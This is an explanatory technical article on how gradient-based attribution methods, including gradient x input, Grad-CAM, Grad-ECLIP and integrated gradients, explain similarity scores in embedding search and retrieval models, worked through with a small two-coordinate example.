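# Gradient-Based Explanations of Similarity Scores in Embedding and Retrieval Models

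## Embedding search and the question of why two items match

Embedding search finds texts, images or other items that are similar in content to a query. A neural network turns the query and each item into lists of numbers called embeddings, and the search system returns the items whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Web search engines and recommender systems work this way, as do many chatbots that fetch documents before they answer.

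For each match, the system computes a single number, the similarity score, without explaining it. One family of methods tries to explain the score by taking its derivatives, which show how it responds to each word of a text or each patch of an image. Further steps turn those responses into a breakdown of the score by word, patch or pair. The demand for explanations is partly practical. In *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) point out that operators of these systems in sensitive fields may have to justify a result, possibly in a legal setting.

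### From words to a ranked list

A text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the kind of network behind most current text models, the layers mix information between tokens, so the vector for "bank" is different near "river" than near "loan". The last layer outputs one vector per token, and pooling combines these into a single vector of fixed length, most simply by averaging. That vector is the embedding, and the network that produces it is the encoder.

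Two embeddings $q$ and $d$ then need comparing. The dot product multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results, $q \cdot d = \sum_k q_k d_k$. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors,

$$\cos(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|},$$

so it depends only on their directions and runs from −1 to 1. If every embedding has length 1, the two measures coincide. In that case, as Bouhsine (2026) proves in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, ranking by cosine also gives the same neighbours as ranking by ordinary straight-line distance.

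Training determines which texts an embedding model treats as similar. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) first averaged the output vectors of BERT, a general-purpose language model, and compared the resulting cosines with human ratings of sentence similarity. The rank correlation was 55 out of a possible 100, lower than the 61 they got by averaging much older word vectors. After they trained the model on labelled sentence pairs, the correlation rose to 75. Different training data would have taught the model a different kind of similarity, so *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) concludes that no single embedding model suits every application.

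Sentence-BERT is a dual encoder, which encodes the two texts separately and compares only their embeddings. It is also Siamese, meaning that it uses the same encoder for both texts. A cross-encoder instead reads both texts together and outputs a score directly. This lets it compare the texts word by word, but it needs a new run for every pair. Reimers and Gurevych calculated that a BERT cross-encoder would need about 50 million runs and 65 hours on one graphics processor to find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences. Encoding the sentences separately reduced this to about five seconds.

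Encoding passages in advance makes search possible. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, split the English Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and computed a 768-number vector for each. They then had to encode only the question when it arrived, and an index returned the passages with the nearest vectors. On real Google queries, the top 20 passages contained the answer 78% of the time, against 59% for BM25, the standard keyword method. They give the example of the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", which is answered by a passage that calls Sauron a "villain". Keyword search has trouble finding that passage, but a good encoder places "bad guy" and "villain" near each other.

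Most modern systems still keep one vector per document, according to Velev and Spitz (2026), who compared 33 retrievers in *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers*. The explanations in the following sections are mainly for these systems.

### A small example

A toy model with two coordinates is enough to show most of what follows. Its encoder only adds up the token vectors. The query is "cheap flights", and each of the two documents has two words.

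| Item | Token vectors | Embedding | Dot product with query | Cosine with query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | cheap (0, 1), flights (2, 0) | (2, 1) | | |
| Document 1 | budget (0, 1), airfare (2, 0) | (2, 1) | 5 | 1 |
| Document 2 | flights (2, 0), delayed (0, −1) | (2, −1) | 3 | 0.6 |

The dot product for document 1 is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, and for document 2 it is 2 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 3. All three embeddings have length √5, so dividing each dot product by √5 × √5 = 5 gives the cosine. Document 1 ranks first although it shares no word with the query. A keyword system would have ranked document 2 first, because only document 2 contains "flights".

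### Why the score explains nothing by itself

With a keyword method the explanation is part of the arithmetic. BM25 adds up one term for each query word found in the document, weighted by how rare the word is in the collection and how often it occurs in the document, as Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) set out in *Latent Terms*. Anyone can read off which word earned how much. The score of a single-vector model is a sum too, but it runs over embedding coordinates, and Velev and Spitz note that it does not split into independent shares for the words. (The toy encoder is a convenient exception, because it never mixes its tokens.)

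Splitting a score by coordinate does not reliably explain a match, because the split depends on the choice of axes. In the toy model, the first coordinate seems to stand for air travel and the second for something like a good deal, so the score of document 2 splits into +4 for the shared topic and −1 for the disagreement. Rotating every token vector by 45 degrees sends $(x, y)$ to $((x+y)/\sqrt{2},\ (y-x)/\sqrt{2})$. The query becomes (3, −1)/√2 and document 2 becomes (1, −3)/√2. Their dot product is still 3, but each coordinate now contributes +1.5, and neither shows the disagreement. Rotation preserves lengths and angles, so both versions of the model return identical results for every query, and the scores give no basis for preferring either set of axes.

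The same thing happens with real vectors. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) reports a cosine of 0.485 between the 300-coordinate vectors for "ultraviolet" and "light", and expresses the vectors in two sets of axes that differ by a rotation. In the first set, one axis whose strongest words relate to spectra supplies 0.296 of the total. In the second, the total comes from many small products on axes with no identifiable meaning. Interpretable axes may therefore exist, but they have to be found, and nothing in training favors aligning them with the stored coordinates. *Word Embeddings* (2020) describes the orientation of the space as random on every training run. For contrastively trained embeddings, the usual kind in search, *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) calls any interpretation of single axes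 fragile unless a further constraint fixes the rotation.

Stretching the axes can also leave a model's output unchanged. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, inserted an invertible linear map into a trained classifier of handwritten digits and undid it in the next layer. The predictions stayed the same, but about 28% of the nearest neighbours by cosine changed. The classifier never used cosine to compare items, so the result is a poor guide to encoders built to be compared that way. Holding embeddings to length 1 during training removes the freedom to rescale the axes, as Bouhsine shows, but the embeddings can still be rotated.

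Individual coordinates also seem to carry little information. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) cites work by Takeshita and colleagues, who deleted up to half of the coordinates at random and saw only minor losses in retrieval.

A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite an embedding as a handful of active features chosen from many thousands, can break the embedding into readable units. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (Park, Kim and Ko, 2025) takes this approach and uses a language model to describe each feature. Given only the descriptions and strengths of one passage's features, people picked that passage out of ten in 94% of cases. However, the rewriting loses information, and searching with the reconstructed embeddings lowered a standard measure of ranking quality from 0.41 to 0.33. A feature such as "economic inflation" also names a theme of the passage without identifying the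 words that produced it. Gradient methods trace the similarity score back to the input without interpreting the embedding's coordinates.

### Gradients, Jacobians and where the methods came from

A derivative measures how fast an output changes when one input changes by a very small amount. The gradient collects the derivatives of a single output with respect to all its inputs. For the function $3x + y^2$ at the point $x = 1$, $y = 2$, the gradient is (3, 4), so a tiny increase in $x$ raises the output by about three times that increase, and a tiny increase in $y$ raises it by about four times. At $y = 5$ the second entry would be 10, so a gradient computed at one point may not hold at another.

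An encoder has many outputs, one for each embedding coordinate. Its derivatives therefore fill a table with a row for every embedding coordinate and a column for every input coordinate. This table is the Jacobian, $J_{ki} = \partial e_k / \partial x_i$, where $e_k$ is the $k$-th coordinate of the embedding and $x_i$ the $i$-th coordinate of the input. A word cannot change by a tenth, so for text the inputs are the numbers in the token vectors. "Cheap flights" has four of them in the toy model, and the Jacobian is

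$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Adding 0.1 to the first coordinate of either word adds 0.1 to the first coordinate of the embedding and doesn't change the second. In a transformer, the entries of the Jacobian differ from text to text, and there are far more of them. With 768 numbers per token and 768 in the embedding, a ten-token query has a Jacobian with 768 rows and 7,680 columns.

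Explaining a model by its derivatives began in classification. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, defined the explanation of a single prediction as the gradient of the class probability at that input. The sign of each entry shows whether raising the feature would raise or lower the probability, and the size shows how strongly. On measurements of iris flowers, the gradients showed that *Iris setosa* is distinguished from *Iris versicolor* by smaller petals, and *Iris virginica* from *versicolor* by larger ones. A single ranking of features for the whole data set would have hidden this difference.

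Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied this to deep image classifiers. If a class score were a weighted sum of pixel values, they reasoned, the weights would measure how important each pixel is. Near a given image, a weighted sum approximates a deep network's score, and the weights of that approximation are the gradient, which can be computed in one backward pass through the network. Displayed as a picture, the gradient's magnitudes form a saliency map, which shows the pixels where a small change would affect the score most. The maps also helped locate objects in photographs, which the three researchers tested in a 2013 competition. They took the most salient pixels as samples of the object and the least salient as samples of the background. Because a map may catch only part of an object, they then used a segmentation program to extend the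 object region by colour, and drew a box around the result. Their error rate was 46.4% without any training on object positions, compared with 29.9% for the winner, who had trained on positions.

A similarity model compares two inputs and has no fixed list of classes to score, so around 2019 several groups adapted saliency maps from classifiers to suit it. *Visualizing Deep Similarity Networks* (2019) mapped how much each image region adds to the similarity of two pictures. *Why do These Match?* (2019) held one image fixed, altered the other and observed how the score changed, which requires no gradients. *Visual Similarity Attention* (2019) replaced the class-score gradient used in earlier methods with the gradient of a similarity score. *Adapting Grad-CAM for Embedding Networks* (2020) computed and stored gradient weights for the training images, then looked them up for each new image.

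A similarity score arises from the interaction of two inputs, so a heatmap on one image is still an incomplete explanation. Opitz and colleagues give this as the reason similarity needs its own methods. For text, *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) therefore assigns shares of the score to pairs of tokens, one from each text.

### Three meanings of "why did this match?"

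Someone who asks why document 2 matched "cheap flights" may want to know what would change its score. The gradient answers this directly by measuring how sensitive the score is to each coordinate. The score is equally sensitive to the document's two words, "delayed" and "flights". Adding 0.1 to the first coordinate of either word raises the score from 3 to 3.2, and adding 0.1 to the second coordinate of either raises it to 3.1.

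The two words contribute very different amounts to the score, 4 for "flights" and −1 for "delayed". Because the query also has words, we can assign the 4 to the pair flights–flights and the −1 to the pair cheap–delayed. These are called pair contributions. In the toy model, we get them by multiplying out the sums. A real encoder's score can't be expanded this way, so contributions must be measured relative to a reference. Integrated gradients, for instance, averages gradients along a straight path that starts at an uninformative reference input, such as a row of padding tokens.

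A person looking at search results often wants to know why one document ranks above another, rather than why either matches the query. Document 1 scores 5 and document 2 scores 3. Each has one word that contributes 4 points, "airfare" in the first and "flights" in the second, and these cancel. The gap of 2 comes from "budget", which adds 1 to document 1, and "delayed", which takes 1 away from document 2. Highlighting the largest contribution in each document would mark "airfare" and "flights", which don't explain the order.

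Park and colleagues tested their feature descriptions on this comparative question. They showed people a query and two passages, with the features active in each, and asked which passage the model had ranked higher. People answered correctly in 90 to 94% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Opitz and colleagues mention a harder version, in which a user wants to know why a particular document is missing from the results. The document's score may be quite high, in which case it is missing because other documents scored even higher.

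## The gradient of a similarity score

A similarity score has two inputs, so taking its gradient requires choosing which one varies. Suppose the query is fixed and the document varies (swapping the roles gives the same formulas). The score is then a function of the document's token vectors, and we differentiate it in two steps, first from the score back to the document's embedding and then from the embedding back to the token vectors.

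### The dot product

Write $x$ for the document's token vectors strung together in one long list, $d = f(x)$ for the embedding that the encoder $f$ computes from them, and $q$ for the query's embedding. In the sum $q \cdot d = \sum_k q_k d_k$, raising $d_k$ by a small amount raises the score by $q_k$ times that amount. The gradient with respect to the embedding is therefore $q$ itself. The chain rule carries it back to the tokens by multiplying it with the transposed Jacobian of the encoder:

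$$\nabla_x (q \cdot d) = J^\top q.$$

Each entry of this product sums one input coordinate's effects on all the embedding coordinates, weighting each effect by the query's value in that embedding coordinate. One backward pass through the network computes the product without constructing the Jacobian.

In the toy model, $J^\top q$ is (2, 1, 2, 1) for both documents, so every word has the gradient (2, 1).

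### The cosine

For the cosine, let a hat mark a vector scaled to length 1, so $\hat q = q/\|q\|$ and $\hat d = d/\|d\|$, and call the cosine $c$. Then $c = (\hat q \cdot d)/\|d\|$. The numerator has the gradient $\hat q$. The length $\|d\|$ has the gradient $\hat d$, since a vector grows fastest when it moves along its own direction. The quotient rule gives

$$\nabla_d\, c = \frac{\hat q}{\|d\|} - \frac{\hat q \cdot d}{\|d\|^2}\,\hat d = \frac{\hat q - c\,\hat d}{\|d\|}, \qquad \nabla_x\, c = J^\top\, \frac{\hat q - c\,\hat d}{\|d\|}.$$

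The same expression appears whenever people train models with cosine similarity. For example, *Right Makes Might* (2026) uses it to make a language model's internal states more similar to each other.

Subtracting $c\,\hat d$ removes the part of the query's direction that lies along the document's embedding, leaving the part perpendicular to it. A step along the embedding would only change its length, which the cosine ignores. In *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, Feng and Watanabe (2026) measured this in retrievers they had trained. For one of them, Contriever, the sensitivity to the length of the document's embedding was about $10^{-20}$ under the cosine, which is zero apart from rounding, and about $10^{-3.5}$ under the dot product.

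The choice of score therefore determines which effects an explanation can show. Feng and Watanabe also trained Contriever with a score that rescales only the query embedding and keeps the length of the document embedding. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of searches that require reasoning, ranking quality was 12.7 with this score and 7.4 with the cosine. When embedding length carries information useful for ranking, a word can raise a dot product by lengthening the embedding, but a cosine map cannot show that effect.

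For document 2, "flights delayed", the cosine is 0.6 and

$$\frac{\hat q - 0.6\,\hat d}{\sqrt5} = \frac{(2,1) - 0.6\,(2,-1)}{5} = (0.16,\ 0.32).$$

Both words have this gradient. The first coordinate matters more under the dot product, but the second, "good deal" coordinate matters more under the cosine because the document already matches the query on air travel.

### Why a perfect match gets an empty map

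Document 1, "budget airfare", has the same embedding as the query, so $\hat q = \hat d$ and $c = 1$. The cosine is at its maximum, where the gradient of a smooth function is zero. Any score computed by multiplying by the gradient is therefore also zero, so methods that use such scores cannot show why the best possible result matched.

Very good but imperfect matches get faint maps because the gradient shrinks as the angle $\theta$ between the two embeddings approaches zero. Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, derive the size of the gradient at an embedding $d$ as $\sin\theta/\|d\|$. They also found that image encoders trained on one collection of photographs produce shorter embeddings for pictures from a different collection. At the same angle, an unfamiliar picture therefore has a larger gradient at its embedding,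 so the overall brightness of a map is a poor guide to the strength of the match.

The cosine does not depend on vector length, which also affects attempts to turn the gradient into contributions. The obvious method is to multiply each token vector by its gradient and add up the products. In document 2, "flights" gets 2 × 0.16 = 0.32 and "delayed" gets −1 × 0.32 = −0.32, so the total is zero even though the score is 0.6.

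The sum of the products over all tokens is the rate at which the score changes when every token vector grows by the same percentage. In the toy model, this growth only lengthens the embedding, which doesn't change the cosine, so the sum is zero for every document. In a real encoder, the growth may also change the embedding's direction, so the sum can differ from zero, but it need not equal the cosine. At the embedding itself, the product $d \cdot \nabla_d\, c$ is always zero.

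Under the dot product, the same multiplication gives "budget" a share of 1 and "airfare" a share of 4, which add up to document 1's score of 5. Many encoders scale their embeddings to length 1 as a last step, and differentiating through that step gives the cosine's gradient, with the same blank maps. Treating the length as a constant avoids this. The shares are then 0.2 and 0.8 for document 1, and 0.8 and −0.2 for document 2, and each pair adds up to that document's cosine. However, these shares no longer describe how the cosine responds to a change in the input.

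### From a vector to one number per word

A token's gradient has as many entries as the token vector, often hundreds, but highlighting a word requires a single number. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) lists three common ways to reduce the gradient to one number: taking its length (norm), summing its entries, or taking its dot product with the token vector.

The norm measures how strongly the score changes when the token vector moves in the direction that changes it most. It is never negative, so it cannot show whether a word raises or lowers the score. In document 2 under the dot product, "flights" and "delayed" both have a norm of √5 ≈ 2.24. The norm also leaves out the token vector itself, which is the only difference between the two words here.

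Summing the gradient's entries gives a signed score, but the sign means little because the sum depends on the choice of axes. Both words get 2 + 1 = 3. After the 45-degree rotation of the axes, which doesn't change any search results, the gradient is (3, −1)/√2 and the sum falls to about 1.41.

The dot product with the token vector is the method known as gradient × input. *ABLE* (2026), which uses it to compare language models, writes it as

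$$\alpha_t = e_t \cdot \nabla_{e_t} S,$$

where $e_t$ is the vector of token $t$ and $S$ the output to explain. Rotating the axes does not affect it, and it separates "flights" (4) from "delayed" (−1). It is less useful for asking what would change the score, because a token with a short vector gets a small number even where the model is very sensitive to it.

Some software multiplies the gradient and the input coordinate by coordinate, then combines the products. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) gives the two usual formulas for combining them. The mean of the products equals gradient × input divided by the number of coordinates. The norm discards the sign, so "delayed" would get +1 and look like a reason for the match. Two maps labeled "gradient × input" can therefore differ on whether a word helped.

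### How good an estimate the product is

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes gradient × input as a first-order Taylor approximation. It extends the slope at the actual input in a straight line to predict how much the score would fall if the token's vector became zero. In the toy model, setting the vector to zero is the same as deleting the word, so the prediction is easy to check.

| Word | Gradient × input, dot product | Gradient × input, cosine | Actual fall in cosine without the word |
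|---|---|---|---|
| budget (document 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| airfare (document 1) | 4 | 0 | 0.55 |
| flights (document 2) | 4 | 0.32 | 1.05 |
| delayed (document 2) | −1 | −0.32 | −0.29 |

For the dot product, the prediction is exact because the toy encoder is linear. For the cosine, it is close for "delayed" and far off for the other three words. Removing "airfare" would cut document 1's score by more than half, yet the gradient predicts no change. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the general problem saturation. A feature can change the output substantially and still have a gradient near zero if the function is flat at that point. Integrated gradients addresses this by averaging gradients along a path.

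Features that act jointly cause a further difficulty. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou et al., 2023) uses the example of a classifier that recognises a study room by computing $3 \cdot \text{book} + 2 \cdot \text{desk} \cdot \text{lamp} \cdot \text{book}$, where each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if not. The paper concludes that gradient × input keeps only the effect a feature has alone and leaves out the joint term, which is true of an expansion around an empty room, where every variable is 0. In practice people take the gradient at the actual input, which counts the joint term three times, once for each object. With all three objects present, the book gets 5 and the desk and the lamp get 2 each, a total of 9 for an output of 5.

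Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (*LibraGrad*, 2024) attribute much of the trouble with gradients in transformers to such products and to divisions. Attention, which mixes information between tokens, multiplies token values by weights that depend on the tokens themselves. If gradient × input recovers each of two factors exactly, it recovers twice their product. Layer normalization subtracts the mean from a vector and divides by the standard deviation, so its output, like the cosine, does not depend on the vector's scale. Mehri and colleagues prove that gradient × input through it is close to zero. If a model normalizes each token vector before doing anything else with it, gradient × input on the raw vectors is therefore close to zero for every word, whatever the score.

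Their remedy treats the attention weights and the divisor as constants during the backward pass, much like holding the embedding's length constant in the cosine. They tested it on an image classifier with four datasets, covering the highest-rated parts of each image first and measuring how badly the model then performed. On this measure, FullGrad+, which adds up gradient × input over all layers, improved from 48.1 to 62.8. The remedy does little for gradients taken all the way back at the input, since plain gradient × input improved only from 37.0 to 38.1, against 26.9 for a random order.

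### Gradient noise

Part of the remaining problem is that gradients in deep networks can vary erratically between almost identical inputs. Many networks compute functions made of linear pieces, and the gradient jumps where two pieces meet. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) points out that the gradient can change sharply between two pictures that look the same to a person and that the model classifies the same way.

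Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, isolated the effect in untrained networks that map one number to another. They computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With a single hidden layer, neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives, but with 24 layers the derivatives resembled white noise. They proved that in plain networks the correlation between gradients at two typical inputs halves with every layer, so less than a ten-millionth remains after 24. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, greatly slow this decline. With suitable rescaling as well, the correlation falls only as one over the square root of the depth.

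*Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) cites Balduzzi and colleagues in warning that gradients become less informative with every added layer. The warning is somewhat too strong for current embedding models, because transformers have skip connections, and because Balduzzi and colleagues analysed untrained networks and expected training to reduce the effect. Even so, trained similarity models can produce noisy maps. *Efficient Explainable Face Verification based on Similarity Score Argument Backpropagation* (2023) adds a cosine layer to a face-recognition network, so that a backward pass can run from the similarity of two faces to their pixels. *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation* (2024) reports that backpropagating the raw score in this way gives visually noisy maps, because the derivatives fluctuate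 or vanish.

Its alternative computes a separate map for each embedding coordinate, normalizes the maps, and weights each one by its coordinate's contribution to the cosine. For two identical embeddings, the weights are the squared coordinates of the normalized embedding, which add up to 1, so a perfect match no longer produces a blank map. But the result depends on the choice of coordinate axes, which is arbitrary for most embeddings.

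SmoothGrad, a more general remedy, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* shows that this computes the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model. The user has to choose the amount of blur. More blur gives a steadier map, but the blurred model resembles the real one less. If the software averages the absolute values of the gradients instead, the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model. Smoothing does little for a perfect match, where the score is at its maximum, because small shifts to either side give gradients that nearly cancel.

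### Gradients as weights on internal features

Another way around noisy input gradients is to stop the backward pass partway and use the gradient to weight features inside the network. Grad-CAM does this for convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image. Each filter, or channel, produces a coarse map $A^k$ of where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of a score $y$ over all $Z$ positions of a channel to get one weight, then adds up the maps with those weights:

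$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad H = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. If we treat the two words of document 2 as positions and the two coordinates as channels, Grad-CAM on the dot product gives 4 for "flights" and 0 for "delayed". The map no longer shows that "delayed" counted against the match.

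Grad-CAM needs a score to differentiate, but an embedding network given a single image outputs only an embedding. *Adapting Grad-CAM for Embedding Networks* uses the triplet training loss as the score. This loss compares an image with one that should be close to it and one that should be far away. Channel weights from a single triplet are unstable, so the method averages them over 50 triplets and keeps only the 50 highest-weighted channels out of 2,048. On photographs of birds, the adapted method put 76% of the heat inside a box around the bird, compared with 61.5% for a single triplet and 54.3% for a uniform heatmap. With Grad-CAM++, a variant that also uses higher derivatives, a single triplet already reached 77.2%, and averaging and channel selection raised this only to 77.6%.

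A map that highlights the bird is sensible, but it does not prove that the network relied on the bird. The weights also come from many comparisons in the training set, so the map shows what tends to distinguish such images but cannot explain why two particular images matched. *Generalizing GradCAM for Embedding Networks* (Bachhawat, 2024) also explains an embedding without requiring a pair of images.

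Grad-CAM is harder to apply to transformers, because they cut an image into patches and have no filter maps. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a similar method to these models. The "feature map" can come from patch vectors, attention weights or several other places in each layer, and each choice gives the heatmap a different mathematical meaning. Most of the papers do not fully specify their method.

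### Grad-ECLIP step by step

*Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a version for CLIP, a dual encoder with one network for images and another for text. The derivation works backwards from how CLIP forms its embedding and doesn't require retraining either network.

The image encoder adds a "class" token to the patches, and only this token's final vector becomes the image embedding. The score doesn't depend on the last layer's patch vectors, so its gradient with respect to them is zero. Ordinary Grad-CAM must therefore use the previous layer, where Zhao and colleagues found that it highlights unrelated spots.

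In the last attention layer, the class token collects information from all positions. Its output is a weighted sum $o = \sum_i a_i v_i$, where $v_i$ is the vector that position $i$ supplies and $a_i$ the attention it receives. Grad-ECLIP computes the gradient of the image–text cosine with respect to $o$, which gives one weight $w_c$ per channel. If the score is roughly linear in $o$, it is roughly $\sum_c w_c\, o_c$, up to a constant. Replacing $o$ by its sum over positions splits this into shares:

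$$\sum_c w_c\, o_c = \sum_i \Big( a_i \sum_c w_c\, v_{ic} \Big).$$

This is gradient × input again, applied deep inside the network. The attention weights $a_i$ turned out to be so concentrated on a few positions that the maps missed relevant regions. Grad-ECLIP therefore replaces them with looser weights $\lambda_i$, which are the raw attention similarities rescaled to run from 0 to 1. ReLU then removes negative shares, and enlarging the grid to the size of the image gives the heatmap:

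$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lambda_i \sum_c w_c\, v_{ic}\Big).$$

For text, the method uses the end-of-sentence token in place of the class token and adds up maps from the last eight layers. The image maps change with the text. For one photograph, the map for "holding" highlights the area around a person's hands, and the map for "standing" highlights the legs. In tests that delete or insert pixels, Grad-ECLIP did best overall among the methods Zhao and colleagues compared.

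The derivation approximates the model by treating the steps after attention as linear and merging the separate attention heads into one. Once looser weights replace $a_i$, the shares no longer add up to a meaningful total, so the map is better read as a ranking of regions than as a division of the score. Zhao and colleagues add that the method does not directly apply to models that fuse image and text in further layers after the encoders.

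### What the calculation requires

All these methods need a score with a derivative. Networks with sharp corners have no derivative at those corners, but inputs almost never land exactly on a corner, and Deng and colleagues reason about such networks using a smooth substitute. Rounding is a more serious problem. If a search system reduces each embedding coordinate to a single bit before comparing embeddings, tiny changes to the input almost never alter the score, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere.

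The gradient is defined by small changes to the vector, but real edits to text change it by much more. For example, replacing "delayed" with "budget" moves the vector by (0, 2). Extrapolating from the cosine's gradient gives a rise of 2 × 0.32 = 0.64, from 0.6 to 1.24, but the true cosine after the edit is exactly 1, the maximum possible.

The calculation also needs the model's weights. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) notes that with full access, a few backward passes are enough for a heatmap. Anyone can download models such as Contriever and CLIP, so they allow this, but several widely used commercial models do not. The documented response for OpenAI's three listed embedding models, text-embedding-ada-002, text-embedding-3-small and text-embedding-3-large, contains the vector, its position in the list, the model's name and a token count, but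 no gradients. Google's newest model, presented in *Building with Gemini Embedding 2* (Löber, Loher and colleagues, 2026), became generally available through two Google interfaces in April 2026. It outputs a vector of 3,072 numbers by default, according to Google's *Gemini Embedding 2* documentation.

A customer with two such vectors can still compute $(\hat q - c\,\hat d)/\|d\|$, the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding $d$, but only the provider has the Jacobian needed to propagate it back to the words. To find out which words mattered, the customer has to change the text, pay for a new embedding, and compare the scores.

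## Contributions measured from a reference input

A gradient describes the score only very near the document, so it is zero at a perfect match. Integrated gradients instead averages gradients along the straight line from a reference input to the document. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method for models with a single input, such as image classifiers. It also applies to a similarity score if the query is held fixed.

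### The formula and its check

Write $F(x)$ for the score of a document with token vectors $x$, and $x'$ for the reference input. The contribution of coordinate $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha .$$

The integral is the average gradient along the line from reference to document, and the factor in front is the change in the coordinate between the two. Adding up the contributions of a token's coordinates gives one signed number for that token. As with gradient × input, rotating the axes does not change this number, provided the reference rotates with them.

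Along the line, the score changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\partial F/\partial x_i$. Integrating a rate of change gives the total change, so

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x').$$

The contributions add up to the difference between the document's score and the reference input's score, a property called completeness. If a reference input of padding tokens had a cosine of 0.3 with the query, the contributions to a document's score of 0.6 would add up to 0.3, and the other 0.3 would not be attributed to any word.

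A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i \approx (x_i-x'_i)\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\Big(x'+\tfrac km(x-x')\Big).$$

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation model. Because of completeness, the user can check whether the contributions add up to the score difference and raise $m$ if they don't. This checks only the total, so a method that assigned the whole difference to the first word of every document would also pass.

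### How a contribution differs from a sensitivity

Sundararajan and colleagues use the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, but the contribution of $x$ measured from a reference of 0 is 1, because moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises $f$ from 0 to 1.

Conversely, a feature that equals its reference value gets a contribution of zero, however strongly the output depends on it. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) describes a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If the reference is all zeros and a patient's blood sugar is 0, the method gives that fatal reading no importance.

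Integrated gradients also avoids the overcounting in the study-room classifier, $3 \cdot \text{book} + 2 \cdot \text{desk} \cdot \text{lamp} \cdot \text{book}$, where gradient × input assigned 9 points for an output of 5. Starting from an empty room, integrated gradients splits the joint term equally, so the book gets 3.67 and the desk and the lamp get 0.67 each, which add up to 5. Deng and colleagues propose that a faithful method should give each feature all of its separate effect and divide all of each joint effect among only the features involved. Integrated gradients meets these conditions. But the desk's score of 0.67 doesn't show whether the desk contributes alone or only in combination with the other objects. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) makes the general point that single-feature contributions cannot reveal an interaction.

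### What counts as no information

Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the reference for images and, for text, a zero vector in place of each token vector. No word has a zero vector, so this reference is not a valid text. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, with zero as the limit. Möller and colleagues instead use a sequence of padding tokens as long as the text. Padding tokens are valid encoder input, although a text made only of them is unusual.

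A black reference makes the method blind to black pixels. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows a killer whale whose black parts get no importance, and any other single colour would cause the same problem. The article goes through several alternatives:

- A blurred copy of the picture asks what the fine detail added, so pixels that resemble their neighbours get little credit.
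- The picture farthest from the original in pixel values avoids the blindness, but it contains a great deal of information about the original.
- Random noise can match some pixels by chance and hide them, so it needs averaging over many samples.
- Real training pictures, also averaged, ask what distinguishes this picture from a typical one.

Averaging over references drawn from a collection $D$ gives the method known as expected gradients,

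$$\mathrm{EG}_i = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\ \alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\right],$$

where $\alpha$ is a random point on the path. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, set out the matching form of completeness, in which the contributions add up to $F(x)$ minus the average score of the references. For a search system, $D$ could be the document collection, and the question would become why this document scores higher than an average one. With text this is awkward, because the formula subtracts token vectors position by position. The fifth word of one document has no natural counterpart in another, and the documents differ in length.

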